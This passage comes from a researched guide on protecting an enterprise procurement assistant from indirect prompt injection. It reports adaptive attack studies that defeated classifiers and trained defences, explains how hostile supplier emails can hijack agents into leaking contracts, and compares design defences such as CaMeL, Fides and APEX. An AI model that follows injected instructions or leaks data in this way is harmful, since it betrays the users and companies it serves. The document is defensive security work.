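or just under 2 percent. In general, if *p* is the share of messages that are hostile, *t* the share of hostile messages the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags, then

P(hostile | flagged) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

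If each alert takes three minutes to check, employees spend about 25 hours a day finding nine or ten attacks. If the software deletes every flagged message instead, the company loses about 500 legitimate messages a day, some of which may be orders. Either way, the filter misses a hostile message every other day on average.

In a sales demonstration where half the messages were hostile, 99.5 percent of the same filter's alerts would be real. A buyer should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate on ordinary business mail. In the earlier example, lowering that rate from 0.5 to 0.05 percent would raise the share of real alerts to about 16 percent, while catching every hostile message instead of 95 percent of them would barely change the share.

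The example also assumes that the 95 percent stays fixed. This is its least realistic assumption, because attackers can change their messages until the filter misses them.

### What happens when attackers adapt

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises to get past a particular defence. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences this way, including classifiers, warnings, delimiters and extra training. They used 100 test cases and two small open models of seven and eight billion parameters.

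They added a string of characters to the hostile instruction and adjusted it until the agent was likely to produce the attacker's tool call. Against a classifier, the string also had to make the text look harmless. The researchers expressed both aims in one quantity to minimise:

L = α L_attack + (1 − α) L_detect

L_attack is small when the agent is likely to make the tool call, L_detect is small when the classifier is likely to pass the text, and α sets the balance between them. When the agent and the classifier tokenised text differently, the researchers minimised the two losses in turn.

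Every defence failed in more than half of the cases. One classifier had caught 61 percent of the original attacks but caught only 1 percent of the adapted ones against one agent and 10 percent against the other. The Llama-based agent had resisted 91 percent of the original attacks with no defence, so the added strings must also have overcome the model's own resistance.

The test favoured the attacker by giving them full access to the internals of both the agent and the defence, which a supplier attacking a commercial assistant doesn't have. Zhan and colleagues also didn't measure how much each defence interfered with normal work.

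Nasr and colleagues largely answered that objection, because most of their attacks needed only the system's responses. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, released their paper in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security, an academic conference, in 2026. The paper covers twelve defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

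All the attacks follow the same loop: propose a hostile text, score how well it works, keep the promising versions and revise them. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four ways:

- Search, in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. Progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the attacking model itself improved through training. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case.
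- Gradient methods, which use a model's internal calculations to choose better tokens. The researchers used these against only one of the jailbreak defences.
- A public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power. They argue that a defence that fails after a day's work on rented processors shouldn't count as secure.

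The table gives their results for the injection defences they tested by search on AgentDojo. Their version of spotlighting used delimiters. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the same tool call appears in both runs. Protect AI's detector, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor are classifiers. The typical number of attempts is the median among scenarios where the search succeeded.

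| Defence | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Success of the standard attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Success of the adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Typical attempts needed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Success of the adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
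| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

The standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the adaptive search hijacked the model in three out of four scenarios. A company that ran only the standard attack would have missed this vulnerability.

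Training models to resist injection didn't work much better. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo, and the search raised it to 96 percent. StruQ, another training defence, failed in every case Nasr and colleagues tried, typically because the hostile text imitated a system message. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. The attackers got past it every time with text that redefined the user's task instead of replacing it. For example, when the user wanted to know whether a message was positive or negative, the text presented that judgement as a step in deciding whether the message was spam.

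The human attackers did better than the automated search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69 percent, while at least one person succeeded in each. The best participant alone managed 75 percent. Spotlighting had no consistent effect in the contest. The share of successful submissions rose from 29 to 44 percent with spotlighting against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fell from 11 to 3 percent against Grok 4. These differences are weak evidence about spotlighting itself because participants varied in skill and effort.

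In tests of the two jailbreak defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, the attacker instead tried to obtain harmful material. The attacks succeeded in 96 to 98 percent of cases against RPO and in 100 percent against Circuit Breakers.

The evidence against relying on any one of the ten injection defences is strong. The results for GPT-5 Mini are more mixed, since the search failed about half the time against spotlighting or PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would overcome that too, but they didn't test it. They also left out systems that fix the agent's tool calls before it reads untrusted text, because their attack would have failed against them in most scenarios.

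### Whether it helps to make attacks more expensive

Defenders reply that a control can be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it. Google argues that several layers together force attackers to use methods that are easier to spot or take more resources. It also trains Gemini on injections produced by an automated attacker, a method Google DeepMind (2025) calls model hardening. SecurityWeek reports that one automated attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, and call classifiers limited but useful because they are easy to add and block unsophisticated attacks.

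PIGuard raised the typical number of attempts needed against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46. How much that helps depends on where the attacker can practise. If every attempt is an email to a real employee, the attacker has to wait for each result and leaves dozens of suspicious messages for the company to find. But if he can buy the same assistant, he can make those attempts on his own account and send the employee only the version that worked. He would probably need more attempts than the researchers did, because their search received the classifier's score each time, which a customer usually doesn't see.

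The argument therefore applies best to an attacker who sends the same crude text to thousands of companies. It is much weaker for a supplier who could win a large contract and can afford a subscription to a widely sold product, and a success rate of 53.6 percent would not deter him.

### What developers report about newer models

The models in those experiments are now old, and developers report much lower rates for their successors. Some of the improvement comes from training on better attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through self-play to find injections, with attacker and defender improving against each other. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had become too good for the usual tests to reveal much.

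In August 2026, OpenAI reported that about 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The average for indirect attacks was 3.77 percent, roughly 75 times as high. The indirect figure is more relevant to a company whose assistant reads outsiders' email. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports a similar gap in OpenAI's October defence scores for GPT-6 Sol, which were 99.99 percent for direct attacks and 97.13 percent for indirect ones.

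Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for single and repeated attack attempts from Anthropic's July report on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic developed the test with the security company Gray Swan and British and American government institutes. The test covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and control of a computer screen, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero for browser agents.

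The table's figures for Google's newest models are Gray Swan's, not Google's. They come from a public tracker that Gray Swan launched in December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the tracker.

| Model | Who reported it | Setting | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI's test environments, with instructions hidden in content from tools | Successful attempts | 3.77% |
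| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, October 2026 | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | Robustness, so higher is better | 97.13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Coding, tool use and screen control | Success on one attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Coding, tool use and screen control | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Browser agent in Anthropic's own software, 129 scenarios | Successful attacks | 0% |
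| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, December 2026 | Gray Swan's tracker | Success within 15 attacks | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan, December 2026 | Gray Swan's tracker | Success within 15 attacks | 2.5% |

These rows don't form a ranking, because the attacks, tasks and ways of counting differ. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports 3.77 percent, whereas Anthropic reports 20.0 percent within 15 attempts, on the test where Opus 5 got 2.0 percent. The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol could both be accurate. Anthropic's comparison puts both models through the same test, but Anthropic helped to design that test and published the result. Nothing establishes that Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon faced the same attacks, so Opus 5's slightly better figure doesn't place it ahead, even though both figures allow 15 attempts and Gray Swan had a part in both tests.

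Safeguards can affect how often attacks succeed more than the choice of model does. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5 percent of the time without the safeguards it had added around the model and 0.5 percent with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. A company that puts the same model in its own assistant may not get those safeguards, so it should ask which ones were active in the test and whether it will have them.

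A test that records no successful attacks needs particularly careful interpretation. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the automatic safety check in Claude Code, its coding agent. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. Heaton (2026) recounts in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that system and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of attempts. OpenAI similarly warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

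Outside tests have also found weaknesses in every leading model. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a Gray Swan contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without the user noticing, and no model was immune. Testers' claims need checking too. PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan found an attack success rate of 2.5 percent for that model.

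Within 15 attempts on Anthropic's test, attackers succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8, released two months earlier. But PYMNTS reports that a 1 percent attack success rate in an earlier Anthropic test was still a meaningful risk. An assistant that reads thousands of emails from outsiders gives attackers many chances.

### Choosing for the procurement assistant

The company should start with the model, because resistance to injection varies widely between models and better training creates no alerts for staff to check. In Gray Swan's tracker, attacks on the most vulnerable model, an open one from Nvidia, succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3 percent of the time. The best published test for choosing a model would have an agent read email and use business tools, with attackers who adapt and get several attempts.

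Datamarking the supplier emails and archive passages is worth trying because it needs little software. The company should check that the assistant still copies prices, part numbers and tables correctly, since a wrong digit in a purchase order could cost more than most attacks. If accuracy falls, it's reasonable to leave datamarking out, because its good results in Microsoft's tests were against simple keyword attacks, not adaptive ones.

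A classifier is harder to justify without a trial. The company could run one on a month of ordinary supplier mail without blocking anything, and count the messages it would have stopped. If there were only a few false alarms a week, the company could hold flagged emails until the buyer had looked at them. If there were dozens a day, she would soon approve them without reading them, and a higher threshold that catches only crude attacks would be better.

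None of these defences justifies giving the assistant the department's API key or letting it send messages to any address, because a supplier who can practise attacks on his own copy of the product may need only one email to get past them.

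## Designing the system so that hostile text cannot choose the action

A company can assume that some supplier will eventually send an email that hijacks the model, and build the assistant so that the supplier gains little from it. The model still reads and writes text, but once it has read something untrusted, ordinary software decides which actions the assistant may take.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a harmful action. The rule covers the agent's answers as well as its tool calls, since an answer can contain a link that carries data out. The researchers think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable security guarantees with current language models, so they describe six designs that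 limit what an agent can do. The limits vary by design, and for a company the lost capability is usually the main drawback.

### Deciding on the actions before reading anything

In the strictest design, the action selector, the model responds to a request by picking one action from a fixed list. It never sees the result, so outside text in the result can't influence it. A customer-service agent might have three actions: show a link to the last order, open the password settings or open the payment settings. The procurement assistant could handle "show me the bracket supplier's contract" this way, with software displaying the document, but it couldn't answer a question about what the contract says.

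Plan-then-execute lets the model read results, but only after it has committed to a list of tool calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John Doe. Before opening the calendar, the model plans two calls, one to read today's entries and one to email John Doe. A hostile calendar entry can't add another call or recipient, because the software runs only what is in the plan. The entry can still change the text of the email to anything the attacker likes.

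A fixed plan of tool calls stops attacks that need an extra call, but not attacks that corrupt a call the user wanted. Suppose a buyer asks a procurement assistant to check a supplier's email against the contract and reply. The plan is to read the email, search the archive and send the reply. If the model chooses the search term after reading the email, hostile text in the email can make it search for a competitor's contract instead. The assistant then sends the competitor's prices to the supplier, using only the three calls in the plan.

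When the plan is fixed, what an attacker can do depends on which arguments the model leaves open. In the John Doe example, the plan sets the recipient at the start, so the attacker controls only the text.

The map-reduce design keeps documents from influencing one another. If a user wants all of this month's invoices sent to the accounts department, a separate model reads each file and can return only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. Other software collects the files marked yes, and a model that never saw the rejected ones writes the email. An attacker can still get a hostile file marked as an invoice, but could have done the same by sending a fake invoice.

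Willison proposed a more general separation, the dual-model design, in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, passes values between them. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a document, the orchestrator stores it under a name such as $VAR. The privileged model can then request a message to $VAR, and the orchestrator inserts the address when it sends the message. Instructions in the document can't reach a model that has tools, but the address may still belong to the attacker.

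These designs all trust the user's request. Context minimisation, the last of the six, covers some cases where that trust is misplaced. For example, a customer asking a car dealer's chatbot for a quote might add text meant to extract a discount. The model first converts the request into a database query. Software then deletes the request from the context, and the model writes its answer from the query's results alone.

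### CaMeL: a program written from the request alone

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, extends the dual-model design. The privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request before any part of the system opens an email. Software called an interpreter then runs the program line by line, records where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

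For the buyer's request to check the bracket supplier's email and reply, the program might look like this:

```
email    = read_mail(from = "bracket supplier", date = today)
prices   = reader("List the part numbers and prices", email.body)
contract = search_contracts(supplier = "bracket supplier")
reply    = reader("Compare the prices and draft a reply", prices, contract)
send_mail(to = email.sender, body = reply)
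```

Here `reader` is the quarantined model. Suppose the email contains hidden instructions for the assistant to collect all the suppliers' contracts and send them to another address.

1. The privileged model writes the five lines from the buyer's sentence. It hasn't seen the email, so the hidden paragraph has no effect on them.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels its contents as coming from an outsider.
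3. The quarantined model reads the body and, in the worst case, obeys the hidden paragraph. It has no tools, so all it can do is return the wrong text. The interpreter stores that text as `prices`, with the outsider's label.
4. The interpreter searches for the bracket supplier's contract, because the program contains that name. Nothing in `prices` can change the search.
5. The quarantined model drafts a reply, which takes on the labels of both the email and the contract.
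6. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy. The reply draws on the bracket supplier's contract and is going to the bracket supplier, who already has a copy, so the policy allows it.

The other contracts stay in the archive because no line of the program fetches them. The attacker can corrupt the price comparison but cannot use it to steal them.

The labels become more important when the request leaves a decision to the email. If the buyer had said "send them the contract at the address they give", the program would have to take the address from untrusted text, and the attacker could supply any address. A fixed program alone would send the contract there. The interpreter can refuse if someone at the company has written a policy that allows contracts to go only to addresses on file for the companies that signed them.

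CaMeL makes an assistant less useful, and two teams with rival defences have measured the loss. *APEX* reports that an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 88.66 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence and 76.29 percent with CaMeL. A second team, He and colleagues, found larger losses on a slightly reduced set of tasks, from 57.61 to 38.04 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 59.78 to 36.96 percent with Llama 3.3. Both teams had an interest in showing large losses, and a team that knew CaMeL better might have got better results. Still, rivalry alone is unlikely to explain a loss of 12 to 23 percentage points on three different models.

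CaMeL was also slow. In tests by He and colleagues with Gemini, a task under attack took an average of 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11 seconds without it. A buyer who has to wait nearly three minutes for a price may go back to looking it up by hand.

The two teams' security results differ. He and colleagues recorded no successful attacks against CaMeL. *APEX* reports attack success rates of 1.11 percent on AgentDojo and 13.77 percent on another benchmark, which places attack tools next to the legitimate ones. Attacks optimised against the agent raised the rate from 10.75 to 26.25 percent on part of that second benchmark. Rates that high are surprising for a design in which hostile text can't add a tool call. They may reflect how the *APEX* team adapted CaMeL to the benchmark, or what the benchmark counts as success. A company that builds its own version should test it rather than rely on the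 design's reputation.

### How labels spread, and why they block useful work

Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, attaches labels to data and uses them to control where the data can go. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes CaMeL and Microsoft's Fides as versions of the dual-model design that add such labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how Fides works.

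Each piece of data in Fides has two labels. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read the data. When software or a model derives a value *z* from *x* and *y*, the new value gets the join of their labels, written

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

Joining a trusted and an untrusted integrity label gives an untrusted label. Joining two confidentiality labels gives the list of people who may read both sources. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both.

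Suppose the purchasing staff may read both the bracket supplier's contract and a competitor's, while each supplier may read only its own. Only the purchasing staff may read a comparison of the two, so the software refuses to send it to either supplier.

Fides checks these labels before a tool call, using policies such as the following:

- An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it and all its arguments are trusted.
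- A message may go out only if R ⊆ S, where R is the set of people who will receive it and S is the set of people allowed to read its contents.

The confidentiality policy limits what a hijacked agent can leak, but doesn't prevent hijacking by itself. A company can apply the integrity policy less strictly to some arguments. For example, it might require a chat message to have a trusted recipient but allow its text to be untrusted.

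Nobody can tell exactly which parts of its context a language model used, so to be safe, the software gives the model's output the join of every label in the context. In an ordinary agent, one outside email therefore makes the whole context untrusted, and the software blocks the purchase order the buyer asked for. Confidentiality labels can be too strict in the same way. If the competitor's contract was in the context, the software blocks even a note to the bracket supplier confirming a delivery date.

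Fides reduces this over-labelling by hiding data from the planning model. When a tool returns something that would worsen the context's integrity label, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still see the trusted parts of the result and pass the hidden ones to other tools.

Sometimes the planning model needs information from the hidden text before it can continue. For example, a user might ask the agent to look for a meeting request in her last three emails and create a calendar entry if it finds one. The planning model then calls a quarantined model, which returns only a yes or no. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a choice from eight options carries three, which is too little to hold an instruction. Fides records the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from untrusted text but reject a paragraph.

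Even if a model can only return yes or no, controlling that answer can be worth a lot of money to an attacker. For example, if the model checks whether an invoice matches an order, a dishonest supplier only has to make it return yes.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used one of the benchmark's standard attacks, in which the hostile text names the tools the agent should call. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged.

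| Design | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Fides with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks alone stopped every attack, even in the ordinary agent. Hiding data in variables mainly let the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks had blocked. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the ordinary agent completed 84 percent without checks and 42 percent with them, while Fides with checks completed 50 percent. OpenAI's o1, which makes fewer mistakes with variables, narrowed the gap by raising Fides's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent.

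Rewriting an email doesn't change its label, so the lack of adaptive attacks is less of a weakness here than in tests of classifiers. The labels are a bigger concern, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and no company has such a list for its own systems. If a company marks too few fields, attacks can get past the checks, and if it marks too many, the assistant refuses more work.

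Some refusals had nothing to do with security. In one Slack task, the agent fetched a list of channels it didn't need, which made its context untrusted and blocked the rest of the task. Costa and colleagues point to newer methods that identify which messages influenced an answer and label it based on those alone, but Fides doesn't use them.

### Checking each action while the assistant works

Several defences from 2026 are designed to avoid these losses. They let the agent read and plan step by step, as an ordinary agent does, but they check each tool call before it runs.

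AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, checks whether outside text caused a tool call. It runs the agent a second time on the same history, with a weakened copy of everything the tools returned. A model makes this copy by turning structured data into ordinary prose and rewording instructions as reports, so that "you should send the report" becomes "the text says someone should send the report". If the agent still proposes much the same call, AttriGuard allows the original. If the call disappears, AttriGuard blocks it. If the second run uses the same tool with different arguments, another model judges whether the original call fits the user's task.

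The rewriting loses detail, so the agent doesn't always work from the weakened copy. With GPT-4.1-mini, an agent given only the weakened copy completed 62 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 71 percent under AttriGuard.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also reruns the agent. Whenever a tool returns something, the system simulates the next step several times without carrying out any actions. In one trial, it replaces the user's request with a fixed question about whether the returned text is trying to direct the agent, which helps it find the passages that do. In another, it keeps the request but deletes those passages. If the agent then no longer proposes the same action, the system treats the passages as the cause and has the agent continue from the cleaned text. It also looks for a gradual shift over three tool results, since some attacks take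 effect only after several steps.

In AgentDojo's office tasks, agents under attack that used AgentSentry, which lets them continue after an alarm, completed 92 percent of what users had asked for. When the researchers changed AgentSentry to stop at each alarm, the figure fell to 55 percent.

APEX checks calls against the user's request instead of rerunning the agent. Before the agent reads any outside content, APEX turns the request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and the permitted sources for each argument. For the procurement assistant, this contract might allow one reply, to the sender of the bracket supplier's email, using prices from that supplier's supply contract. When the agent proposes a call, software rejects it unless every argument can be traced to a permitted source.

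APEX also plants decoys, random strings that it puts in place of some outside values or adds to lists. It places them where an agent doing the user's task would have no reason to use them. If one appears in a proposed action, the agent has used information the task didn't require. On one benchmark, removing the contract check raised the attack success rate from 0 to 57.6 percent, while removing the decoys had no effect. On a benchmark of poisoned MCP tools, removing the decoys raised the rate from 0 to 6.45 percent, so each check catches attacks that the other misses.

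*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) focuses on where an action sends something. An email's sender has its own field, while an injected instruction usually arrives in free text such as the body. SPILLWAY collects addresses and account numbers from the dedicated fields. It allows a call if the user named the destination, or if the destination came from such a field and doesn't also appear in free text. A small set of rules covers indirect requests, and a model can reconsider some refusals. Other rules delete text that looks like an instruction before the agent reads it. Since most decisions need no model, SPILLWAY added less than one model call per task and under half a second.

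The table summarises each team's tests of its own method.

| Method | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | 0% on AgentDojo (882 cases per attack) | 4 of 61 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6 of 61 with Llama 3.3 | 58% and 67% with Gemini; 60% and 54% with Llama |
| AgentSentry | 0 of 949 cases on AgentDojo with each of three models | 2 of 19 | 78% and 76% with GPT-4o; 86% and 80% with Qwen3-Max |
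| APEX | 0% on five benchmarks, 0.56% on a sixth | 0% on parts of three benchmarks | 89% and 87% on AgentDojo with DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| SPILLWAY | 0 of 2,847 cases on AgentDojo across three models | Not tested; attacks made for other targets succeeded in 0 to 1.4% of cases | 54% and 52%, averaged over three models |

AttriGuard had the most demanding adaptive test. The attacking software had information about how the defence worked and which calls it blocked, and it could make 200 attempts per case. On the same cases with Gemini, the software beat three other defences between 30 and 82 percent of the time, and raising the limit to 500 attempts produced no more successes against AttriGuard. He et al. don't claim that AttriGuard is provably secure, because the agent still reads the hostile text while it plans.

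AttriGuard did less well when another team tested it. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the full benchmark with other models, using fixed attacks, and found average attack success rates of 1.5 to 7.3 percent. It also interfered with 21 to 26 percent of harmless tasks. The team was promoting a competitor, AgentSentry, but had less reason to distort its results on AgentSentry's own weaknesses. Of 96 longer attacks on AgentSentry, in which the hostile text took effect late, returned from the agent's memory or came in pieces from several sources, 11 succeeded. The two adaptive attacks that worked presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so they contained no instruction for AgentSentry to find and delete.

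*APEX* has the best figures, but its adaptive tests cover only the cases to which each attack applied, and no other team in this group has tested it. The same attacks improved against other defences in the paper's own tests, which suggests that they were reasonably strong.

SPILLWAY's results need the most caution. Lim and colleagues replayed attacks that others had made for undefended agents or different defences, and nobody had adapted them to beat SPILLWAY. One of its deletion rules also matches the markers around AgentDojo's standard attack, which helps in that test but wouldn't help against a supplier who writes an attack in ordinary prose. The destination check doesn't depend on such markers, and in tests with one model it kept the attack success rate at zero without the deletion rules.

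For the procurement assistant, the destination check has the same weakness as a list of approved suppliers. SPILLWAY finds the attacker's address in the sender field of his own email, so it would allow a reply that sends him a competitor's prices. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a destination check can't evaluate the content. Either a confidentiality label on the competitor's contract or an APEX contract that named the permitted sources would stop that reply.

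All these figures come from simulated offices, banks and travel agencies. Zhang and colleagues also tried AgentSentry on OpenClaw, the agent that the altered Cline package installed, using calendar, file, email and web tasks. AgentSentry raised an alarm in 113 of 120 attacked tasks and in 2 of 60 harmless ones. This setting is closer to daily use, but the researchers still wrote the tasks and attacks. In their AgentDojo tests, a harmless task took 38 seconds with AgentSentry and 17 without it. Microsoft has published code and a tutorial for Fides, so a company can try labels on its own tasks before adopting them.

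### What the guarantees leave out

The strongest of these designs guarantee something about the assistant's actions, but not that what it writes is true. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that summarises three emails and sends the summary to a user's coworker. One of the emails can contain an instruction to the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and Fides will send it because the user asked for a summary to go to that person. A stricter policy could also require the text to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send a summary of any outsider's email. AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, doesn't try to stop attacks that only change text. A supplier who can't use the assistant to steal a contract may therefore still be able to use it to persuade the buyer that his prices match the contract.

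The guarantees also depend on who wrote the request. CaMeL's program is safe from a hostile email because the privileged model writes it from the buyer's request alone. In SearchLeak, the attacker's link supplied the request. CaMeL would have turned it into a program, and only the policy checks could have kept the attacker out of the mailbox. Fides also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and AgentSentry does not cover malicious ones, so a company using either must still check the MCP servers it connects.

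A policy can allow the wrong action even when there is no attack. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tasks, the user asked the agent to change her password if it found a suspicious transaction. Fides hid the transaction descriptions from the model because they were untrusted. The model judged one transaction suspicious by its size alone and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the model had looked only at trusted data. In APEX, a model writes the contract for each task, and if it misreads an ambiguous request, the software enforces a contract based on that misreading.

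Information can also leak without appearing in any message. Fides guarantees only that confidential data doesn't flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it, and anyone who can see the agent's actions may still infer something from them. Suppose a policy lets the procurement assistant automatically accept any quote below the competitor's price. Each acceptance or refusal tells the supplier whether his quote was lower. By halving the remaining range each time, he could find the competitor's price among 1,024 possibilities with ten quotes. Costa and colleagues considered a guarantee that would rule out such inferences, but found it too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything confidential could then do almost nothing an outsider might notice. Fides also doesn't cover leaks through the timing and size of network messages.

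The largest practical gap is in tasks where the next step depends on what a document says. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks and found that this applied to 5 percent of the office tasks and 10 percent of the travel tasks, but to about 43 percent of the Slack tasks and 44 percent of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, and Fides is right to refuse them. *APEX* acknowledges that its contract can't fully express a request such as "execute the TODOs in this email" either. It suggests that the company limit who may give such instructions and what they may authorise, and that the user approve any change to those limits.

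A company should therefore sort its employees' requests by whether they always take the same steps, and choose a design for each kind. Checking a quote against a contract or confirming a delivery date always does, so the procurement assistant can run it as a fixed program. The steps for "Deal with this morning's email" vary with the messages, so a quarantined model could choose from a short menu for each one: compare prices, confirm a date or pass the message to the buyer. A hostile email can cause the wrong choice but can't add an option, so the company should leave off the menu any action an outsider must never be able to trigger, such as issuing a purchase order.

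## Setting permissions, approvals and network limits

A company that buys a finished assistant can decide what the assistant may read, which actions it may take, where it may send data and when it must ask a person, even though the company usually can't turn it into a fixed program. A company that builds its own assistant makes the same decisions and can enforce them more strictly. Removing access is a sensible first step because anything the assistant can't reach needs no token, network rule or approval later.

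### Why the buyer's own permissions are too broad

File permissions control who can open a file, regardless of the reason. This rarely mattered when people worked by hand, because a buyer opened a supplier's contract only if she wanted to read it. Her AI assistant may open the same contract because of instructions in an email from a competing supplier. The assistant is then a confused deputy, because it uses her permission on behalf of an outsider, which the permission was never meant to allow.

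Google gave a similar reason in November 2026 for changing how agents connect to its products. It said it had built its older interfaces "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*. (OAuth is a common standard for issuing access tokens.)

Old sharing settings increase the possible loss. Suppose that during a merger six years ago, someone shared an archive of 6,000 contracts with the whole purchasing division. A buyer there has opened perhaps 40 and doesn't know the rest exist. Those contracts had some protection because she wouldn't look for them, but her assistant can search all 6,000 in seconds, and so can an attacker who hijacks it. Correcting the permissions is the lasting fix, but it may take weeks of asking departments who should see what. In the meantime,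 hiding the most sensitive folders from the assistant is quicker.

### Removing access nobody needs

The administrator should find out who needs each source and tool in the inventory. A month of usage logs shows only part of this, so the administrator also has to ask the departments. A source that nobody used in October may be essential for the annual accounts. Removing the assistant's access to whatever nobody needs is the most dependable control a company has. The assistant can't leak data from a source it can't reach or read hostile text planted there, however persuasive the attacker is.

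Restricting an assistant through its settings fails when a setting covers less than its name suggests, as with the Rovo web-search switch, or when the vendor adds new functions. ITHome's *IT 管理员称微软 Copilot 可擅自修改企业 OneDrive / SharePoint 文件，恐引合规风险* reports one administrator's complaint that Copilot could edit company files after a typed request, even if the user had not named the file or explicitly confirmed the change. The administrator found no setting that blocked only these edits, and instead switched off a broader feature, Work IQ, through the licences. Microsoft says its existing Copilot policies still apply to the new editing functions, and nobody else in the report repeated the test. Even so, companies should recheck their settings whenever a vendor announces new functions.

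After changing a restriction, the administrator should test it in a fresh request by trying one item the assistant is allowed to use and one it is not, as OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* recommends.

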